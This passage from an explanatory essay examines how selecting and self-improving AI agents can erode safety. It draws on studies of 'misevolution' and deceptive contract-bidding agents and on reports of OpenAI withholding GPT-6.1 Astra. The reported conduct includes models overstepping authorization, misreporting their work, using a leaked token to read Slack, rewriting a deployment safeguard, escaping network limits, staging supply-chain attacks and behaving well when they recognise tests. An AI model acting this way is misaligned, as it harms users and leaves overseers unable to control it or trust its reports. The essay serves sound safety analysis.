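A decline in safety can be harder to notice because the agent still finishes its ordinary work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents that improve at ordinary tasks also become more likely to carry out harmful requests. They call such unintended changes "misevolution".

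In the test closest to an operator's choice, a program searched for the workflow, or sequence of steps, that let an agent solve the most problems in a set of harmless coding tasks. The program started with a single step that wrote an answer and tried changes for 20 rounds. The agent refused 36.3% of a separate set of harmful coding requests before the search and 5.6% with the winning workflow. The share it carried out successfully rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

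The winning workflow, which wrote three answers and then picked one, looked innocuous. The best agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine had also come to make several attempts and choose among them. Shao and colleagues found that the selection step tended to pick the more detailed answer. For an ordinary problem, that may well be the best answer, but for a harmful request it could mean choosing a working attack over a harmless imitation. Telling the agent to consider safety when it picked an answer raised refusals only slightly, to 13.1%.

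Shao and colleagues don't report how safe the rejected workflows were. Any workflow that picks the fullest of three answers might have had the same effect, whether or not it won the search. The result shows that a selector who looks only at coding scores can end up with a less safe agent, but not that higher scores generally go with fewer refusals.

Their other tests of agents changed one agent over time instead of choosing among several. A coding agent summarized lessons from its own work over three rounds and then consulted them. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. A reminder that the lessons were only for reference raised it to 66.9%.

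Another test produced behavior much closer to zeal. A simulated customer service agent remembered how customers had rated its actions. Between its fiftieth and sixtieth conversations, it granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It then began treating refunds as a way to get high ratings, and its previously stable rate of unsafe answers jumped. Shao and colleagues warn that such an agent may offer refunds nobody has asked for, which would presumably please customers at the business's expense. However, this is an incentive effect, because the agent was responding to a reward, and the evidence comes from one simulated series of 100 conversations.

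*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) tracked refusals over a longer period. Models from three families refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests at first and about 70% to 75% after 500 steps of self-improvement. Most of the fall came in the first 200 steps, after which the rates levelled off. The paper predicts a further collapse in longer runs, but its figures don't show one. The methods appear to alter the models themselves, so the result is better evidence about training than about an operator's choice among agents.

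*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, calculates that a loss of 1% per generation would compound to 40% after 50 generations. This assumes a constant rate, but the refund agent changed suddenly and the refusal rates in the longer study stopped falling. The survey argues more broadly that "safety is costly, and evolution optimizes costs away" unless the selector also scores safety. The token market gives this argument some support, since accuracy required extra tokens there and nobody scored it.

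### Agents told to win contracts

Despite its title, *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that revised their own strategies, not selection among agents. The agents competed for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each agent had information about its own abilities and limits, and its instructions made being chosen by the client its only goal. GPT-4o played the client and also checked the bids for false claims. After one session, each agent reviewed it and rewrote its strategy once.

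When the instructions didn't mention deception, the revision raised GPT-5's win rate from 6% to 48% and Qwen3-Max's from 8% to 44%. The share of conversational turns that contained a falsehood also rose, from 64% to 78% for GPT-5 and from 52% to 68% for Qwen3-Max.

But most of the dishonesty was there before any revision. Depending on the model, agents made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions before revising and in 90% to 98% afterwards. It is also unclear how far lying explains the extra wins, because the agents had seen their opponent's bids and could improve their own honestly. Agents whose revision aimed at honesty could win too. Gemini won every contract that way, but it made more false claims per session than when its revision was unguided.

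Ying and colleagues compared each agent with its earlier self, as Lazear did with Safelite's fitters, and found that it pursued its goal more effectively after feedback. No one discarded losing agents or copied winning ones, so this is much closer to an official learning what pleases the minister than to a minister promoting zealots. Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that rare alternatives can't displace once it is common. A single revision can't show this, which would require a population in which honest and dishonest agents compete over many generations.

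### What operators count

In the experiments that kept some agents and dropped others, researchers set the rule for choosing among them. Pilgrim and colleagues assume that operators try out different prompts, drop those that perform badly and copy those that perform well. Vallinder and Hughes imagine users replacing an agent that does worse than its peers. Both scenarios are plausible, but neither group observed a business making such a choice. Their studies therefore don't show how firms decide which agents to keep, or whether acting without being asked usually helps or hurts an agent's chances of being kept.

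Which agent the operator keeps depends largely on what the score includes. Suppose one agent finishes 80 tasks out of 100 and stays within its limits, while another finishes 86 but does unrequested damage in four of them. An operator who counts only finished tasks keeps the second agent, but one who also deducts for damage keeps the first if the deduction for each incident is greater than the value of one and a half finished tasks. If the operator discovers only two of the four incidents, the deduction for each has to be greater than the value of three finished tasks.

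Overreaching agents don't necessarily finish more tasks. In the first tests by Qu and colleagues, the most restrained product finished the most, but Goel and colleagues found a less favorable pattern on longer coding tasks. To find out which pattern its own work follows, an operator would have to record unrequested actions separately.

Unlike a user clicking a thumbs-up, operators often pay for the damage an agent does, which gives them a reason for caution. A company whose service agent gives away refunds will eventually see them in its accounts, even if every customer rates the agent highly. But the accounts won't show damage to others, such as a supplier whose records the agent has altered.

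## GPT-6.1 Astra: a developer declines to release a model that overreached

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to add to ChatGPT and to its coding agent, Codex, in October. In internal tests the model had gone beyond what it was authorized to do and misreported its work. By contrast, OpenAI had released the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. Astra's fault also resembled an ambitious official's zeal more closely than GPT-4o's flattery did.

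### What the tests found

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the company did not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September. In some tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately disclose which actions it had taken.

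Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a model that had become better at finishing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. But it would also carry on without asking the user, and it sometimes used outside tools or services when that was unsafe. Jain said it was still difficult to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles.

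Cursor's reward rules suggest how training a model not to be lazy could cause overreach. Cursor's penalty for doing nothing made it worthwhile to act even when acceptance was less likely. If a developer similarly penalizes a model for giving up, the model will act in more doubtful cases, including some where it should have asked. This is only a possible explanation, because OpenAI was still planning to investigate the cause when it shelved the model.

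None of the press reports gives a rate of overreach, so GPT-6.1 may have overreached slightly more often than GPT-6 or many times as often. The reports also don't mention an A/B test, so we can't tell whether users preferred the model OpenAI declined to release, though it was better at getting work done.

OpenAI had a separate problem that month with an agent that it said was using a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra. On 20 September, during a training run, the agent got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

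### A refused model can still have descendants

Under the Argentine army's up-or-out system, officers who were repeatedly passed over for promotion had to leave. A developer, by contrast, can withhold a model from the public and keep training it, so every candidate in the next round of selection can be a version of a model that no customer ever used.

OpenAI seems to have kept this possibility open. Digital Trends reports that the company planned to keep refining the underlying model, and that the work could help shape later versions of GPT-6. "Underlying model" might mean the base model, which comes out of the first stage of training on text, or the finished GPT-6.1.

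Suppose GPT-6 oversteps its limits in 3% of some set of tasks and GPT-6.1 does so in 9%. Suppose also that two of the six extra percentage points come from the new base model and four from the fine-tuning that followed. Before any attempt to train the overreach away, a successor trained afresh from the base model would inherit a third of the increase, while one that continued from the finished GPT-6.1 would inherit all of it.

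OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, fifty days after declining to release GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) doesn't say whether OpenAI built it on GPT-6.1, on the same base model or on the older GPT-6. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the AI commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI's summary of its safety tests, according to which GPT-6.2 performed similarly to GPT-6 on most tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's risks and safeguards, has a section called "Blocker Deception".

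The developer declined to release GPT-6.1 partly because it gave misleading accounts of its own work. A fault of the same kind, perhaps milder, reached the public seven weeks later in GPT-6.2. GPT-6.2 may have inherited the fault from GPT-6.1, but similar training could also have produced it again in a model with no parameters from GPT-6.1.

### Did overreach rise from one version to the next?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of unauthorized supply-chain attacks by OpenAI's models on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people will install. In the simulation, a model works on a hard cybersecurity exercise after earlier attempts have failed, and someone seems to have left the internet connection on by accident. Other language models simulate the result of everything the tested model does, so it can't harm a real system.

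According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on software outside the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

The rate depended heavily on how clearly the instructions stated the limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports early AISI results in which Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% is well below the 29.2% that AISI later published, perhaps because AISI had changed the scenarios or what it counted as an attack.

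Astra tried to ask for permission 81% of the time, according to the early results, which neither of the older models ever did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Greiser had also treated permission to use his own judgement as a reason not to ask again. The two cases are alike only in how vague the permission was, but the similarity suggests that an operator who wants an agent to ask first must make sure that somebody answers.

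OpenAI's own tests mostly suggest the opposite. The table shows the system card's comparison of Sol and Astra on the same measures, along with AISI's published result. "Misaligned" here means contrary to what the user or developer intended.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Retried or evaded a command that a safety monitor had blocked | 5% | 0% |
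| Attacked a decoy outside a very hard hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused a misaligned outcome in office software | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Severe flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Completed an unauthorized supply-chain attack (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI designed most of these situations to provoke failures and ran the models without their usual safeguards, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. The coding tasks are more realistic. OpenAI took past requests from its own staff, had each model continue the work with simulated tools, and used a monitoring model to flag misaligned behavior. A severe flag means the model did something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. If the two models were equally prone to this, a split as uneven as 34 to 73 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons.

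Some of Astra's severe flags were for clear cases of zeal. When a user asked it to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications, it extracted the service's secret access token and used it to read Slack messages. When another user wanted emergency changes deployed from an unreviewed branch, Astra rewrote the safeguard that blocked this. Flags for searching for credentials became more common with Astra, although total flags fell.

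The results don't show a steady rise in overreach. From Sol to Astra, it fell on OpenAI's measures but rose on AISI's. OpenAI reports that it then rose in GPT-6.1, which the company never released to customers, and that GPT-6.2 behaved about as well as GPT-6 on most tests. Escalation would also require a developer to keep preferring models that overreach more, and OpenAI evidently stopped doing so at GPT-6.1, if not before.

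### Capability, training and choice

AISI's figures count completed attacks, and a model completes an attack only if it both tries and succeeds:

share of runs with a completed attack = share with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

The published results, 6.3% for Sol and 29.2% for Astra, could arise even if Astra was no more willing to attack. For example, if each model had tried in 35% of runs (an invented figure), Sol would have succeeded in 18% of its attempts and Astra in 83.4%. Willingness may have risen as well, since Help Net Security quotes AISI as saying that Astra also carried out a range of unauthorized activities at a higher rate, but some of those activities require skill too.

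Astra was far more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later AISI test in which the models had permission to attack a simulated company network. AISI had built the network without planting a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra gained control in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 and $168 with GPT-6.2. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake made the task easier than AISI had intended, but all three models attacked the same kind of target.

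Changes to Astra's training are the most plausible reason overreach fell in OpenAI's tests, though Astra may also have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. OpenAI credits changes throughout training, from the choice of text in the first stage to the grading in reinforcement learning. It also penalized cheating and unauthorized actions wherever they appeared in training. Greater capability can't explain the drop, because a more skilful model can find more ways round access restrictions and should get round more of them unless something makes it less likely to try.

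It is harder to explain why Astra left the decoy alone in OpenAI's test but attacked outside software in AISI's. Both tests used very hard cybersecurity tasks and required the model to infer some of the limits. OpenAI built its test after its agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The company says it did not create training exercises to match the test. Astra may have learned to recognize one kind of forbidden shortcut better than another.

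Inheritance is also unlikely to explain everything, since the behavior is not confined to OpenAI's models. In October 2026 AISI published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorized supply-chain attack during an AISI test. The two companies' models belong to separate lineages, but both companies train agents to persist at difficult tasks, which could produce the same fault in both.

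As with the GPT-4o update, nobody can measure selection's contribution without scores for the rejected candidates. GPT-6.1 is the only rejected candidate in this series that the developer has said much about. In that case the developer selected against overreach, so the overreach must have come from changes made before the decision.

### Natural selection or domestication?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, gives a general reason to expect such faults to spread. Hendrycks argues that natural selection operates on any systems that compete and vary, and that species that are selfish towards other species usually do better than altruistic ones. By the same logic, he expects that AI agents may be more likely to persist if they pursue their own interests with little regard for humans, which he considers a potentially catastrophic risk.

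"Selfish" has a technical meaning here. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, uses it for traits that expand AI systems' influence to the detriment of humans. For example, an AI system counts as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand, because people then lose some control. The system need not want this outcome, so Hendrycks's argument can apply to models that have no ambition, just as selection can make hens more aggressive even though no hen is trying to leave more descendants.

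The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that AI development is closer to domestication. Farmers decide which animals breed and can choose docile ones, whereas in the wild an animal's own success determines how many descendants it leaves. Developers likewise decide which models to copy and train further. Boudry and Friederich argue that even a ruthless market need not favor selfish models, because people can select for obedience. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that went feral, reproducing without human supervision, could be very dangerous.

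OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 looks like domestication. The company noticed a trait it disliked and kept the model off the market, even though it had become more capable. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had not gone feral in Boudry and Friederich's sense either. They escaped from an evaluation, but breaking into a company's servers gave them no influence over which model OpenAI would train next.

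But a breeder's control doesn't guarantee a docile animal. People had always chosen which birds would breed in the commercial line whose hens died in such numbers in Craig and Muir's shared cages, and Muir's gentler line was domesticated too. The two lines differed in the trait the breeder measured and the cage in which he measured it.

OpenAI also controls some stages of selection much more closely than others. People decided not to release GPT-6.1, but during reinforcement learning, software reinforces an enormous number of actions according to their scores, and nobody inspects each one. If an unauthorized shortcut raises the score and the monitoring misses it, the shortcut becomes more common in the next version. OpenAI wrote the scoring rules, but this stage is more like natural selection in an artificial environment than like a farmer choosing a calf.

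Hendrycks's argument also fits one change that OpenAI did not want. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, was less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI released Astra anyway, judging that better behavior and additional safeguards outweighed the loss of monitorability. A capable model thus replaced one that was easier to oversee, as *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* would predict.

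Human control over which models are built and released may weaken as models do more of the work of building their successors. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has released after finding that it met the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The rating describes the model's capabilities, and people at OpenAI still decide what to train and release. If they came to rely on models to choose the training data and compare the candidates, models would increasingly control the selection of their successors.

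### What the refusal cost

Even if every developer selects its models carefully and controls them completely, nobody controls which developers prosper. If customers prefer agents that finish more work, and a developer gets more work out of its agents by letting them overreach, careful developers will lose customers and the typical agent in use may become more zealous. Hendrycks's argument is most persuasive here, because competition can select among companies as well as models.

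OpenAI's refusal had some commercial cost. It came just before the company's annual developer conference, where OpenAI has often unveiled products. Bloomberg describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing fiercely for business customers, and reported in November that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

But the commercial loss was limited. GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for less than a month, and OpenAI could keep selling it without the improvement. A replacement arrived within two months, days before Anthropic was due to list its shares. Releasing GPT-6.1 would also have been risky. The attack on Hugging Face and a separate intrusion into an Australian health database had already brought OpenAI heavy scrutiny, and another incident involving a model it knew to be faulty would have been hard to defend.

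The case therefore shows that a developer can hold back a model despite commercial pressure, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a rival were clearly ahead and no substitute were available. Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had both called for slower AI development that September. A common pace would make it easier to hold back a model, because a company that did so would have less reason to fear that its rivals would overtake it in the meantime.

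### How a safety test can select for hidden faults

A developer that catches a faulty model can discard it or retrain it, and the choice affects how much the test is worth afterwards.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate models overreach, and a test catches 80 of them without failing any sound model. If the developer discards those 80, 20 of the remaining 920 models are faulty, or about 2%. If it instead retrains the 80 until they pass, and half of the repairs only teach the model to behave during the test, 60 of the 1,000 models are faulty, or 6%. Those 60 are the 20 that the test missed and the 40 with a hidden fault. Every remaining model passes the test in both cases, so the developer can't see the difference from the pass rate.

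Repeating the test widens the gap. The next table covers the case where the 20 faulty models passed by luck, so the same test would catch 80% of them next time, while the 40 with a hidden fault always pass.

| | Faulty models if the developer discards failures | Faulty models if it retrains them |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 10% | 10% |
| After one round | 2.2% | 6.0% |
| After two rounds | 0.4% | 5.2% |
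| After many rounds | Almost none | 5.0% |

Discarding removes most of the remaining faulty models each round, but retraining can't bring the rate below 5%, because half of the original 100 faulty models end up with their fault hidden.

Discarding the models that fail also has a weakness. If the 20 passed because they recognized the test, they would pass every time, and the rate would stay at 2.2%. Models that recognize a test would also have gone from a fifth of the faulty models to all of those remaining. A developer that built its next batch on the remaining models would start with fewer faulty ones, but its old test would catch none of them. The same selection occurs whether a model behaves well in tests deliberately or because test conditions happen not to trigger its fault.

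We don't know which kind of repair OpenAI attempted on GPT-6.1's lineage. Withholding GPT-6.1 is like discarding a model, but continuing to refine the underlying model is more like retraining. If OpenAI refined it until it passed the tests that GPT-6.1 had failed, a good score on those tests would be weaker evidence than before. The company said it would try to find out what caused the overreach, which should lead to fewer cosmetic repairs than penalizing each failure.

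A new test can find some of the hidden faults. If it caught 80% of the 60 faulty models left by retraining, discarding those 48 would leave 12 faulty models among 952, or 1.3%. OpenAI did part of this with GPT-6 Astra. It built its tests of warnings and blocked commands after Astra had finished training, so training could not have prepared the model for those tests in particular.

New tests are less useful against a model that recognizes tests in general. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for OpenAI, found rates of 41.1% to 50.6%, depending on how long the model reasoned. In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo cautioned that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial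 evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra so often showed awareness of being evaluated and the testing lasted only three days.

More awareness of being tested doesn't prove that safety tests have been selecting for it. A more capable model will notice more signs of a test even if nobody has trained it on one, and the still more capable GPT-6.2 showed more awareness than GPT-6. OpenAI also checked whether awareness explained Astra's lower rate of severe flags in the coding tasks. When it excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. But that check excludes only awareness the models expressed, and Astra's written reasoning had become a less reliable guide to what it was doing.
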